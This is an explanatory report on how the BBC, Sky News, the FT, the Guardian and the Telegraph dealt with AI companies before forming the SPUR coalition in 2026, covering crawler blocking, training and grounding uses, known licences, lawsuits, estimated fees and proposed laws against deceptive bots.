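# AI licensing deals and disputes of the BBC, Sky News, FT, Guardian and Telegraph before the SPUR coalition

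## Five publishers and how AI companies use their journalism

On 26 February 2026 five British news organisations launched a coalition, Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR), to set common standards for how artificial intelligence (AI) companies use journalism. The five were the BBC, Sky News, the Financial Times (FT), the Guardian and the Telegraph. Until then each had dealt with AI companies alone. The FT and the Guardian each had several AI contracts, including one with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Sky News had one known contract. The BBC and the Telegraph had none, according to Tobitt's *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping* (2026). The BBC had threatened to sue one AI company, and the Guardian was suing another.

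The five publishers are unlikely allies. CJR's *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026), written by a director of the Guardian's parent company, notes that the Telegraph and the Guardian sit at opposite ends of the political spectrum and compete in most other respects. The five also make their money differently, which greatly affects what an AI company can take from each.

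### What each publisher lives on

The BBC is Britain's public broadcaster, funded mostly by an annual licence fee that households pay to watch live television. Its news website is free to read in Britain, so a lost visit costs the BBC little money directly. Its managers have more reason to worry about whether the public gets BBC news undistorted and still recognises it as the BBC's, because the case for the licence fee depends on both.

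Sky News is a free-to-watch channel owned by Sky, the pay-television company that the American group Comcast bought in 2018. It routinely sells old material to outsiders. Ponsford (2026) reported in *Reuters adds 37 years of Sky News content to its video archive* that Reuters had taken over the licensing of Sky's news footage from Getty.

The Japanese publisher Nikkei has owned the FT since 2015, and the paper's managers committed to subscriptions early, as Nieman Lab (2024) recounts. Around 3.5 million people pay for its content and events, and revenue reached a record £566 million in 2025, according to Tobitt's *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025* (2026). Most FT articles sit behind a paywall, so an AI answer that gives away the substance of one competes with what the FT sells.

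The Guardian keeps its website free and asks readers for contributions. Its parent company's only shareholder is the Scott Trust, according to MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Reports Worldwide Revenue Hike*. The Guardian's *Guardian Annual Report* (2025) counts more than 1.3 million recurring supporters. Ponsford's *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation* (2026) puts revenue in the year to March 2026 at £282 million, about half the FT's. In the United States, digital donations bring in 70.7% of revenue and advertising around a quarter, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Both depend on people visiting the Guardian's own site, because readers who see the newspaper only as a citation in a chatbot are unlikely to donate.

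The Telegraph, like the FT, sells subscriptions. Its chief executive said digital subscriptions had grown by a third over three years, VideoWeek (2026) reported, during a long fight over who would own the paper. That fight was still going on in February 2026. The investment group RedBird IMI had an interest in the paper but could not turn it into full ownership after Parliament intervened, as The National (2026) explains. The Daily Mail's owner had made a bid, which regulators were examining, according to Dawn's *German media group Axel Springer buys UK’s Telegraph for $766 million* (2026). Eight days after SPUR's launch, the German publisher Axel Springer agreed to pay £575 million, and it completed the purchase on 30 June. A company up for sale has some reason to avoid committing its archive to a long licence, though whether this influenced the Telegraph's managers is a guess. Axel Springer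 had licensed its own titles to OpenAI in December 2023.

### One article's path through an AI system

Suppose the FT publishes a scoop about two banks planning to merge. An AI company can use that article at four points, and the publisher's position is different at each.

An AI company's use of an article usually begins with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their content. Search engines have run crawlers for decades, and publishers let them in because search results sent readers back. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the licensing standard Really Simple Licensing, told the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, that this was the internet's "implied contract" and that it no longer holds with AI. At this point a publisher can sell access, for instance by charging per crawl, or refuse it. The simplest way to refuse is through robots.txt, a file that lists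 the pages crawlers may visit, but crawler operators are free to ignore it. If a crawler copies the article anyway, the publisher loses most of its control over what happens to it next.

Blocking an AI company's crawler does not necessarily keep an article from that company. Services such as Exa and Parallel scrape the web for others and offer free credits. According to Abu-Fadel's *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (2026), a developer can get articles through these services much faster than it can negotiate permission.

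A company may then use the copied article for training, which sets an AI model's internal parameters before anyone asks the model a question. For a language model, the developer's software has the model predict each next word in enormous amounts of text and adjusts the parameters (billions of numbers) to improve the predictions. The merger story changes those numbers very slightly. Models can sometimes reproduce passages word for word, but they contain no separate file of FT articles that an engineer could later delete.

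The main thing a publisher can sell to AI companies is its archive. The Associated Press, for example, licensed its text back to 1985 to OpenAI for training. That deal is one of the earliest entries in Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026), a running list of news publishers' AI deals and lawsuits. A publisher can also sell other uses of its articles without allowing training, as Le Monde did when it let the AI search company Perplexity use its articles in answers.

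Refusing AI companies permission comes too late to protect articles they have already used. Danish publishers, who jointly sued OpenAI in a case they announced in February 2026, allege that the company trained on their articles until at least the summer of 2024 and gave them no way to opt out before the summer of 2023 at the earliest. If they are right, even a publisher that opted out on the first possible day could protect only what developers had not yet used. The head of the Danish group also told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI does not dispute the training but will not pay for it.

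The models people use on the day the merger story appears were trained before it was published, so their training did not include it. AI companies deal with this through grounding, which engineers also call retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks whether the two banks are merging, the product searches for recent coverage and places passages from the FT's article alongside the question in the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages.

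Fresh reporting is most clearly valuable for grounding, and news agencies have sold it to AI companies as a feed. Agence France-Presse supplies its text stories in six languages to the French developer Mistral, and the Associated Press supplies real-time information for Google's Gemini app. Refusing grounding gives a publisher more bargaining power than refusing training, because the AI company needs new reporting every day. But this holds only if the company cannot get the same facts from a rival, and it usually can. Once the FT has broken the merger story, for example, a dozen other outlets will report it within hours.

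Grounding can also leave a publisher unaware of how its articles are used. The AI company holds the records of when and how its product retrieved, cited or relied on them, and a publisher without a contract has no claim to see those records. Retrieval, citation and use as evidence are separate events. For example, an answer might take its central fact from an FT article but link only to somebody else's rewrite. Granger (2026) reported in *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard* that SPUR later asked AI companies to track the three separately.

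The last use is display, where the user sees a summary, quotation or extract. Publishers who sell display rights, the permission to show this material, normally ask for attribution, which means naming and linking to the publisher whose article the answer used. The Washington Post gave OpenAI permission to show summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT. The New York Times sold Amazon the rights to display summaries and short excerpts together with training rights, so one contract can cover several uses, or each can be licensed separately.

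At this point, the publisher loses a visit from the reader. Only a third of users say they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% say they rarely or never do, according to the Reuters Institute. These figures are self-reported, so they are rough. After Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above ordinary search results in May 2024, US data from the analytics company Similarweb showed more searches ending without a click and fewer readers reaching news sites from search. By October 2026, Google referrals to publishers had fallen by a reported 33% worldwide, a Reuters Institute figure cited in The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI summaries from other changes in search and readers' habits, but the summaries probably contributed,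 since many users don't click past them.

When a reader settles for an AI summary instead of clicking through to the article, it hurts the five publishers in different ways. The Guardian loses a chance to show an advertisement or ask for a donation. The FT and the Telegraph lose a potential subscriber, and perhaps an existing one who decides that the summary is enough. The BBC loses little income, but it gets blamed if the summary garbles its report and still carries its name.

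### What a publisher can do alone

A publisher acting alone can block crawlers, sell a licence, complain to the AI company or sue it. Publishers usually combine these approaches.

Publishers can block AI companies without anyone's agreement, but doing so costs money. Jon Slade, the FT's chief executive, told a conference in June 2025 that publishers were spending "an enormous amount of money", more every year, "in just trying to hold stuff back", as Tobitt reported. Blocking alone protects a publisher's work to the extent that the block holds, but it brings in no AI income.

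AI companies that license journalism pay publishers for permission to use it, and sometimes also provide technology or usage data. Some contracts pay a fixed sum. Others pay by use, such as Amazon's contract with Reach, the publisher of the Mirror and the Express. The start-up ProRata gives publishers a share of the revenue from AI answers that draw on their articles. According to CJR, Microsoft has been building a marketplace that would pay publishers when AI products use their content, with its own Copilot assistant as the first buyer.

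In all of these, a publisher negotiating alone is in a weak position. David Buttle, a former FT employee who now works on SPUR, told the Reuters Institute that the news industry is fragmented while the other side of the market is a handful of companies with endless resources. Madhav Chinnappa, who spent more than a decade at Google, told the same interviewer that OpenAI appeared to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Britain doesn't fit that pattern. OpenAI signed the FT, then News Corp, which owns the Times and the Sun, then the Guardian. But these deals hardly help a publisher that hasn't signed, because each one gives OpenAI another source of British news and makes it easier to do without the next publisher.

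A complaint, whether a private letter or a public threat to sue, costs the publisher little money and doesn't commit it to anything. It commits the AI company to something only if the threat is credible.

Publishers can sue to force an answer, and by June 2026 Tobitt had counted around a dozen claims against OpenAI since the end of 2023 and around six against Perplexity. But courts are slow, and Roger Lynch, the chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, told the US Congress that many media companies could go out of business before the litigation ended. He later signed a deal with OpenAI. A lawsuit can also lead to a contract, as it did for the Brazilian newspaper Folha, which sued OpenAI and settled by signing a commercial agreement.

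### The known deals and disputes

The table lists what Tobitt had recorded for the five publishers up to SPUR's launch. Cohere is a Canadian developer of AI models.

| Publisher | Counterpart | Date | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Perplexity | 20 June 2025 | Threat of legal action |
| Sky News | ProRata | 21 November 2024 | Revenue-sharing licence |
| FT | OpenAI | 29 April 2024 | Content licence |
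| FT | ProRata | 7 August 2024 | Revenue-sharing licence |
| FT | Microsoft | 1 October 2024 | Content agreement |
| FT | Google | February 2026 | AI pilot agreement |
| Guardian | ProRata | 21 November 2024 | Revenue-sharing licence |
| Guardian | Cohere | 13 February 2025 | Lawsuit |
| Guardian | OpenAI | 14 February 2025 | Content licence |
| Guardian | Google | 11 December 2025 | AI pilot agreement |
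| Telegraph | None known | – | – |

In February 2025, the Guardian sued one AI company and announced a contract with another the next day. These actions are consistent if it objects to unpaid use of its journalism and not to AI companies as such.

Eight of the ten entries are agreements, and Tobitt gives no sum for any of them. Companies normally keep such terms secret. When Sky News joined ProRata, Sky News's executive chairman, David Rhodes, said in a statement published by ProRata that Sky was "securing our company's massive investment in fair and accurate news reporting", but he gave no price, duration or limit on use. Most of the publicly reported sums are for other publishers' deals and come from journalists. The Wall Street Journal valued News Corp's contract with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, and put Amazon's payments to the New York Times at $20 million to $25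 million a year. The magazine publisher Future, by contrast, said that its OpenAI deal was "not financially material". This range is too wide to infer the price of the FT's or the Guardian's deals from another publisher's contract.

From here on, "announced" means that a party to the deal stated the term in public, "reported" means that a news outlet published it without such a statement, and words like "probably" mark an inference. For example, the FT's partnership with OpenAI was announced as covering both current journalism and the archive. Tobitt infers from the archive's inclusion that the deal serves training as well as grounding, which is likely but is not a published term.

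A gap in the table does not prove that a publisher had no deal. Thomson Reuters' chief executive said in March 2024 that the company had struck "a number" of deals with AI developers for Reuters news, but did not disclose the buyers or the prices. Publishers can evidently sell to AI companies without naming them, so Sky News's single entry is a minimum. The evidence is firmer for the BBC and the Telegraph, because Tobitt states that neither had signed a licence.

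## The BBC and the Telegraph: blocking crawlers and signing no licence

When the BBC and the Telegraph helped found SPUR, neither had a publicly known deal licensing its journalism to an AI company. Both had to rely on blocking crawlers, which no publisher can do fully reliably.

### How a publisher keeps crawlers out

Most publishers start with robots.txt. The entry below turns away GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training text, and CCBot, which belongs to the non-profit Common Crawl:

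```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

"User-agent" is followed by the name a crawler uses for itself, and the slash after "Disallow" means every page on the site. Common Crawl copies a large part of the web and gives the copies away, and AI developers have trained many models on them. If a publisher blocked only GPTBot, its articles could still reach OpenAI through Common Crawl.

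Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and Ponsford (2026) reported in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* that generative AI companies widely ignore it. That claim is probably too broad, since OpenAI and others publish instructions for blocking their crawlers.

Two BBC employees described further problems with robots.txt to a workshop on internet standards. In *Some suggestions to improve robots.txt*, Needham and O'Hanlon (2024) pointed out that a publisher has to notice each new AI crawler and add it to the file, and that an operator can easily give its crawler a false name. The file also has no good way to distinguish between uses if, for example, the BBC wants to let a search engine index an article but not let anyone train a model on it. Needham and O'Hanlon wanted publishers to be able to state their permission by purpose, including training and retrieval-augmented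 generation. This has legal weight in the European Union, where copyright law lets publishers reserve their work from text and data mining by machine-readable means.

Google offers a separate robots.txt setting, Google-Extended, for its AI products, but this setting did not keep articles out of the early AI summaries in Google's search results, according to the Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT’s responses change*.

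A publisher can go further and have its server return an error message instead of the article. Each request arrives with the name the visiting software gives and the internet address it came from, which the server can check against lists of known AI crawlers. This works whether or not the crawler's operator agrees, but only if the server recognises the crawler. An operator can program a crawler to give the name of an ordinary web browser and send its requests through thousands of home internet connections, so that each request looks like a reader's.

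Some scrapers pose as people and others as Google's crawler, according to Tobitt's *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (2026). Fake Google crawlers are easier to detect because Google publishes the IP addresses its crawlers use. A publisher can tighten its filters to block scrapers that pose as people, but this also locks out some real readers, who may be paying subscribers at the Telegraph.

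Bots account for 49% of website traffic, according to Fastly figures reported by Tobitt. Fastly, which delivers web pages for other businesses and sells protection against bots, classed 99% of that bot traffic as unwanted or unverifiable. The 99% includes both bots that copy articles without permission and bots whose purpose nobody could establish, so it is better evidence of how little websites know about their visitors than of how much content AI companies take.

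A paywall is the strongest technical barrier when the server sends the full article only to people who have logged in, but many publishers don't build it that way. Some sites send the whole text to everyone and hide it on the screen, so a crawler can still read it in the page's code. Others let Google's crawler past the paywall so that their articles rank in search results, which gives operators of other crawlers a reason to copy its name. The BBC can't use a paywall for British readers without giving up the idea that its news is for everyone.

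The BBC's terms of use require permission to use its content. They don't prevent copying, but may help the BBC bring a legal claim afterwards. In June 2026, 31 British websites backed by the campaign group Movement for an Open Web tried to make such claims cheap by adding "search-only contracts" to their terms. These typically charge an AI company £500 for each article it copies without authorisation. If the company doesn't pay the invoice, the publisher can start a county court claim, which costs around £50. Ponsford reported that the campaigners think a publisher can prove the copying by questioning the chatbot. That seems optimistic, because the chatbot's answer may come from somebody else's version of the story. A court would also have to accept that a contract forms when a bot opens a web page.

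These barriers protect only the publisher's own website. Once a Telegraph article is published, copies turn up on aggregators, archive sites and social media, and other outlets rewrite it. AI companies can also buy articles from scraping services. The media consultant Matthew Scott Goldstein has estimated this trade in scraped content at $1 billion, using data from a company called Mordor.

### The BBC's block and its archive talks

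Rhodri Talfan Davies, the BBC's director of nations, set out the broadcaster's principles on generative AI in October 2023, according to Fortune (2024). The Decoder's *The open web hasn't given in to chatbots yet* lists the three principles: to act in the public interest, to put talent and creativity first, and to be open about content made with AI. The BBC also said it had blocked the crawlers of OpenAI and Common Crawl. Davies said the block was meant to "safeguard the interests" of licence-fee payers, according to ChannelNews' *BBC Blocks Data Scrubbing But Open To AI-Powered Journalism*.

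The BBC was willing to deal with AI companies. In the same statement, which Needham and O'Hanlon quote, it objected to scraping "without permission" and said it wanted to agree "a more structured and sustainable approach with technology companies". Its block was not unusual, since almost half of the 1,148 news publishers in a survey by the journalist Ben Welsh had blocked at least one AI crawler.

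According to Robson (2024), in *BBC in talks to sell archive to tech companies*, the FT reported that by March 2024 the BBC was discussing selling technology companies access to its archive for AI training, and named Amazon as one company that had met the BBC. In a statement published by Arab News, the BBC said it had "no agreement" allowing any organisation to train commercial generative AI models on its archive, but it didn't deny the talks. The BBC confirmed that it was looking at developing its own language model, whose output only the BBC would use. It has announced no archive sale since.

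Public funding gives the BBC reasons both to sell its archive and to hold back. The BBC earns very little from advertising, according to The Asia Business Daily's *BBC Plans AI Development... Discussing Content Deal with Amazon*, so licensing would bring in money that it can't easily get elsewhere. But British households have already paid for the archive, and if the BBC sold it to Amazon for a secret price, it would struggle to show them that the price was fair. It would probably also have to check many old contracts with writers, musicians and outside producers, few of whom could have agreed to AI training when they signed.

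Blocking has a disadvantage for a public broadcaster too, because people increasingly ask chatbots about the news. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put news queries to four AI tools and looked at which outlets they cited. IPPR's *Revealed* found that the BBC did not appear in any of the answers from ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. ChatGPT cited the Guardian, which has a contract with OpenAI, in 58% of answers.

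This is some evidence that the block works, at least on OpenAI, because otherwise Britain's most popular news source would probably appear in at least a few answers. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT makes no use of BBC journalism, since ChatGPT can still draw on another outlet's rewrite of a BBC story. Blocking also did not prevent a dispute with Perplexity, which the BBC threatened to sue in 2025.

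The BBC has not publicly explained why it has signed no licence. Its stated principles don't rule one out. Price, control over how AI products present its news, and the difficulty of clearing rights are plausible obstacles, but nobody involved has confirmed any of them.

### The Telegraph's years without an owner

The Telegraph's blocking is less well documented than the BBC's. Its paywall keeps much of its journalism from casual crawlers, and its chief executive, Anna Jones, spoke on the panel where the FT's chief executive said publishers were "all" spending heavily to withhold their content. The Telegraph probably blocks some AI crawlers, but that remark doesn't establish which ones.

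The Telegraph has stated its public position on AI mostly in joint statements. In 2023 one of its executives joined counterparts from the Guardian, the FT and Le Monde in calling on publishers to "get control" of their intellectual property (Maher, 2024, *Guardian CEO Bateson ready to 'do a deal' with AI companies*). Jones later signed a letter asking the government to support copyright protections against AI before a vote in the House of Lords (Press Gazette, *How Google forced publishers to accept AI Overviews*).

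In February 2026 Jones signed SPUR's open letter, whose signatories wanted AI developers to get journalism through "responsible licensing frameworks". Tobitt reported that they also said publishers' archives had already become "foundational training material for AI systems". So Jones publicly favoured licensing in principle and did not think publishers had kept their work out of AI models.

The Telegraph has not publicly explained its lack of a deal either. The most obvious possible reason is its ownership, because a long licence could have put off buyers. According to Tobitt's *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal* (2026), Lloyds Bank took control of the Telegraph's parent company in June 2023 to recover debts owed by the Barclay family, and at least four serious contenders for the paper came forward before Axel Springer completed its purchase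 three years later. Those three years cover almost the whole period in which AI companies were signing deals with British newspapers. Brooker's *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs* (2026) quotes a memo sent to staff after the sale, which said the Telegraph had had "limited ability to invest, adapt and move at the pace the market demanded" while it was for sale. The memo was about the business as a whole, though, and Brooker quotes nothing from it about AI licences.

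The Telegraph's accounts, however, suggest it could have used an AI company's money. Tobitt's *Axel Springer gave Telegraph £7m loan months before takeover* (2026) reports that the Telegraph made a pre-tax loss of £3.9 million in 2025 on revenue of £273.2 million, and that Axel Springer lent it £7 million months before agreeing to buy it. A short contract would not necessarily have put off a buyer. Perhaps no AI company offered enough. OpenAI had already signed deals with three of the Telegraph's rivals, and Ponsford's *The prisoner's dilemma* (2026) reports that Anthropic, another possible customer, had signed no news licences by August 2026.

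The Telegraph also had subscription income to protect. It had 947,000 digital subscribers at the end of 2025, 12% more than a year before, and its digital subscription revenue rose 8% to £87.4 million. But revenue from its travel and other lifestyle journalism fell 20%, which the Telegraph blamed on traffic lost to Google's AI Overviews. Blocking AI crawlers such as GPTBot does not prevent that loss, because Google builds the Overviews from pages that its ordinary search crawler collects.

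The Telegraph's new owner, Axel Springer, has no objection to AI licences. It has a contract with OpenAI and, since 2024, a partnership with Microsoft. But its American title Politico is suing Cohere, as Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) noted. Neither Axel Springer nor OpenAI has announced that their contract now covers the Telegraph, and they have not published the terms that determine whether it extends to titles bought later.

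The most visible change so far has been to jobs. On 23 October 2026, less than four months after the takeover, the Telegraph announced up to 100 job cuts and an ambition to become a "global, AI-powered" business. Brooker reported that managers named licensing, puzzles and events among the areas where they want to build revenue. Licensing could mean AI licences, but newspapers also license articles to other publishers and their names to product makers.

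Neither the BBC nor the Telegraph has announced an AI licence since SPUR's launch, but this is weaker evidence that they have not signed one than it was in February. According to Ponsford, Google has been offering most major British news publishers confidential AI deals, and some have signed in secret.

### The call for a ban on deceptive bots

In October 2026 the heads of eight national newspapers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a law against bots that hide their identity. The signatories included Telegraph editor Chris Evans, the chief executives of the FT and the Guardian, and the publisher of the Sun. They wrote that "unidentifiable bots are taking valuable content" (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*). Newspaper bosses lobbying for a law have every reason to make the problem sound large, but their companies have paywalls and technical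 staff, and they asked the government to make bots identify themselves because they couldn't do it themselves.

The Conservative MP Damian Hinds, who sponsors the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill, wants anyone whose bot takes content from a website "to say who you are and what you'll do with what you take" (InPublishing, *New bill targets anonymous bots that target UK websites*). The bill would also require operators to say how to contact them, but it would not ban scraping. Its long title also covers the registration of operators (UK Parliament, *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill*, 2026).

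If operators complied with the law, blocking at the server would work much better. The Telegraph could let in a crawler that indexes pages for search, turn away one that collects training text, and know which companies to send a price list. But the law would not recover copies that AI companies or brokers already hold, and an operator who fakes a browser's identity from abroad might ignore a British register too. Knowing who runs a crawler also would not settle whether that company has to pay for training.

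The bill may not get that far. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an MP outside the government, and such bills rarely pass without ministers' help. MPs were due to debate it on 16 October, the day the newspapers' appeal appeared. Burnham could also bring in a similar bill.

American publishers want much the same thing. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would fine AI crawlers that conceal their identity up to $53,000 per violation (Stan, *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*, 2026). Its supporters introduced it in the Senate on 18 November with the backing of 131 organisations (News/Media Alliance, *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill*, 2026). By June, New York's legislature had already passed a state bill to address publishers' difficulty in suing companies they can't identify. It would let a news organisation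 seek a subpoena requiring a service provider to identify whoever was behind a crawler, and then claim damages.

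## The FT and Guardian licences with OpenAI, and the FT's with Microsoft

On 29 April 2024 the FT sold OpenAI access to its articles, including those behind its paywall, while the BBC and the Telegraph were withholding such access. It was the first major British news publisher to announce such a deal, according to *FT becomes first UK newsbrand to announce licensing deal with OpenAI* (Tobitt, 2024). The Guardian announced its OpenAI licence on 14 February 2025, the day after it joined a lawsuit against Cohere. Nobody has published either contract, so outsiders know the terms only from the companies' announcements and what their staff have told reporters.

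### How the terms compare

| Term | FT, 29 April 2024 | Guardian, 14 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Current articles and the archive, including paywalled articles | Current articles and the archive |
| Training | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Display in ChatGPT | Selected summaries and quotes | Summaries and extracts |
| Credit | Attribution and links | Attribution and links |
| Payment | Yes, amount secret | Yes, amount secret |
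| ChatGPT Enterprise | The FT had already bought it for all staff | The Guardian would roll it out |
| New products | The FT and OpenAI would develop them together | The Guardian would develop them with OpenAI's software |

The two announcements differ most on training. In OpenAI's *We’re bringing the Financial Times’ world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024), which repeats the FT's own announcement, the companies said they wanted to make OpenAI's models more useful "by incorporating FT journalism". This could mean training the models on FT articles or letting ChatGPT look them up (grounding), since both could make it more useful. TechCrunch quoted the same line with "learning from" in place of "incorporating", which sounds more like training. According to Nieman Lab's *The Financial Times inks new licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood confirmed that the company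 gets the FT's archive, including articles behind the standard and premium paywalls, and can train its models on it.

OpenAI (2025) did not mention training when it announced the Guardian deal, and neither did the Guardian in the statement Press Gazette quoted. The Guardian said its reporting and archive would be "available as a news source within ChatGPT", which describes grounding. Their silence doesn't show that the contract forbids training. They may have agreed on training without announcing it, or OpenAI may have seen little need to pay for it, since the Guardian's website is free and earlier models had probably learned from years of its articles.

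The Guardian's wording also fits a change in what AI companies buy. Rob Kelly, who hosts Media & the Machine, keeps a list of 99 AI licensing deals. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he said the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but training is now the emphasis in only 40 to 50% of deals. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the fall is probably smaller than it looks.

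Neither publisher has said whether it gave up the right to sue OpenAI over past training. OpenAI had reason to want such a waiver, because the New York Times had sued it four months before the FT signed. TechCrunch pointed out that paying publishers is one way to avoid more such lawsuits.

On the same day, OpenAI told ChatGPT's users that they would get "extended summaries" of Guardian reporting, while the Guardian spoke of "short summaries" and extracts. Each company had its own audience to please, and the contract may allow both. Length matters to a publisher that needs people to visit its website, because a reader who has seen 250 words of a 600-word story has much less reason to open it. The FT's summaries would be "select", but neither the FT nor OpenAI explained who selects them. Both also declined to tell Nieman Lab what the promised "rich links" to FT articles would look like.

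The FT was already an OpenAI customer when it announced its licensing deal, having bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT sold to companies, for all its employees earlier in 2024. Engadget's *The Guardian is the latest news organization to partner with OpenAI* described access to ChatGPT Enterprise as something OpenAI provides "in return", which would mean the Guardian is paid partly in software. OpenAI said only that the Guardian would be rolling the product out, and the Guardian may well be paying for it.

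The FT's announcement goes further on joint work, committing the two companies to developing AI features for FT readers. The FT had launched one such feature the month before, a tool that answers subscribers' questions using two decades of its articles. The companies did not name any product they would build together.

TechCrunch understood that the FT's licence was non-exclusive and that OpenAI was not buying a stake in the FT. The licence covers only the FT, not Nikkei's other titles. CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) records that Nikkei has since sued Perplexity for copyright infringement, so the FT's owner, like the Guardian, is licensing journalism to one AI company and suing another.

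### The FT in Microsoft's morning briefing

The FT's licence with OpenAI was non-exclusive, which let the FT license the same journalism to Microsoft five months later. On 1 October 2024 Microsoft announced Copilot Daily, in which its AI assistant reads out a short summary of the news and weather. Microsoft said it would pay publishers for the content it used but did not say how much, according to ExchangeWire's *Bing introduces AI powered overviews* (2024). The FT was one of the authorised sources, along with Reuters, Axel Springer, Hearst Magazines and the USA Today Network, and Microsoft (2025) still listed it the following January.

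As announced, the FT's deal with Microsoft is much narrower than its deal with OpenAI. Microsoft fetches current articles and summarises them in a single product, and it said nothing about training.

Copilot Daily could still hurt the FT. In *Why Microsoft Copilot Daily launch is 'moment of significance' for news industry*, Buttle (2024) argued that AI search summaries take away visits from people looking something up, whereas a morning briefing competes for people who open a newspaper's app out of habit. Publishers have spent years building those direct visits because no search engine can take them away. The FT counted more than 700,000 habitual users of its website in 2025, according to Tobitt. Buttle thought the first version of Copilot Daily was rudimentary, but imagined one tailored to a user's diary and favourite columnists. He also expected many readers to keep using newspapers' own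 apps because they value an editor's judgement of what is important.

Buttle listed the terms that a publisher would have to settle before signing: which articles the AI company can summarise, how long the summaries can be, whether it gets articles at once or after a delay, and how the publisher can end the deal. These details could matter as much as the fee. If the FT broke news of a bank merger, a delay of a few hours would let its subscribers read the story before Copilot's users could get it for free. The FT has not said what it agreed with Microsoft on any of these points.

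### What the licences might be worth

The fees OpenAI pays the FT and the Guardian are secret, and other publishers' deals give only a rough range. At the low end, The Information reported in January 2024 that OpenAI was offering some publishers between $1 million and $5 million a year. Nieman Lab cited a Bloomberg report that Axel Springer's contract would bring in tens of millions of euros over three years. That is at least about €7 million a year, though it covers several large titles.

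The table below compares the reported sums with the two publishers' latest annual revenue. It converts dollars to pounds at about 74 pence to the dollar, the rate used by Tobitt (2026) in *Viner says Guardian has seen decade of booming foreign and reader revenue*.

| Reported deal or offer | Per year | In pounds | Share of FT Group's £566m | Share of the Guardian's £282m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's lowest offers, January 2024 | $1m | £0.7m | 0.1% | 0.3% |
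| OpenAI's highest offers, January 2024 | $5m | £3.7m | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Amazon and the New York Times, 2025 | $20m–$25m | £15m–£19m | 2.6–3.3% | 5.3–6.6% |
| OpenAI and News Corp, 2024 | $50m | £37m | 6.6% | 13.2% |

News Corp's figure of $50 million a year is the reported $250 million divided evenly over five years. It is a poor guide to the FT's fee, because News Corp was licensing several titles, including the Wall Street Journal, the Times and the Sun. News Corp has also maintained its price. Tobitt reported that by June 2026 it had licensed its content to Meta for up to $50 million a year.

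These fees matter more than their share of revenue suggests. A publisher has already paid for the articles, so a licence fee is nearly all profit. Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's licensing business, called such income "gravy". FT Group made an operating profit of £51.8 million in 2025, and a fee of $5 million would be about 7% of that. The Guardian's operating business spent £24.3 million more than it took in during the year to March 2025, according to the Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). A fee of $5 million would have covered about 15% of that gap.

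The FT's published results don't show what OpenAI pays. *Financial Times reports global revenue boost to £540m for 2024* (Tobitt, 2025) gives figures for advertising, individual subscriptions, events and consulting in the year the deal was signed, but none for AI licences. An AI fee could be counted in the division that sells subscriptions and other services to companies, though this is a guess. The operating profit of the FT's main British company rose from £7.3 million to £18.3 million in 2025. AI fees may have helped, but the FT also had 9% more digital subscribers and its best year for advertising since 2012.

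Guardian Media Group's *Annual report 2024/25* (2025) includes content licensing in "other revenues", together with job listings, events and philanthropy. These brought in £37 million, down from £41 million the year before. That total could have included very little OpenAI money, because the deal was only six weeks old when the financial year ended and the Scott Trust counts licence income gradually over the life of a contract or as the customer uses the content.

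The following year's results give a rough upper limit. Ponsford reported that the Guardian took £126 million from digital readers in the year to March 2026. That leaves £156 million from other sources, compared with £169 million the year before. But the earlier figure included about £18 million of print revenue that the Guardian lost when it sold the Observer. Excluding that, other revenue grew by about £5 million.

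That £5 million is the net change in income from print sales, advertising, events and all licensing, including the Guardian's deals with ProRata and Google. If OpenAI were paying the Guardian what it reportedly pays News Corp, the Guardian's other income would have had to fall by around £32 million, or about a fifth, in one year, which is very unlikely. A fee like the New York Times's would have required a fall of at least £10 million elsewhere, which would be bad for one year but is possible. A fee in the range of OpenAI's early offers is easily consistent with the figures.

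### Visits, credit and data

Seven months after the deal, Keith Underwood, then the Guardian's chief financial and operating officer, gave his reasons for signing. He told Tobitt (2025), in *Guardian financial chief*, that he wanted AI licences to respect the Guardian's intellectual property, reach new audiences and bring "brand attribution and traffic back to our core sites". Neither the Guardian nor the FT has published how many readers arrive from ChatGPT, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the deals delivered that traffic.

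Press Gazette tested ChatGPT with two prompts when the Guardian deal was announced. Asked to summarise the day's news from the Guardian, ChatGPT gave 260 words of bullet points with no link to the newspaper. Asked about a copyright dispute over James Bond, which the Guardian had reported exclusively, it gave a 140-word summary with a small Guardian link at the bottom. Two prompts are a very small test, and OpenAI may not yet have put the new terms into effect. But the second answer is close to what the contract provides for, an attributed summary with a link, and many people would read the summary without going on to the Guardian's article.

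The IPPR's test of AI tools found that OpenAI now often credits the Guardian. The licence may be the reason, but the Guardian also publishes a lot of news without a paywall, which makes it an easy source for any AI company.

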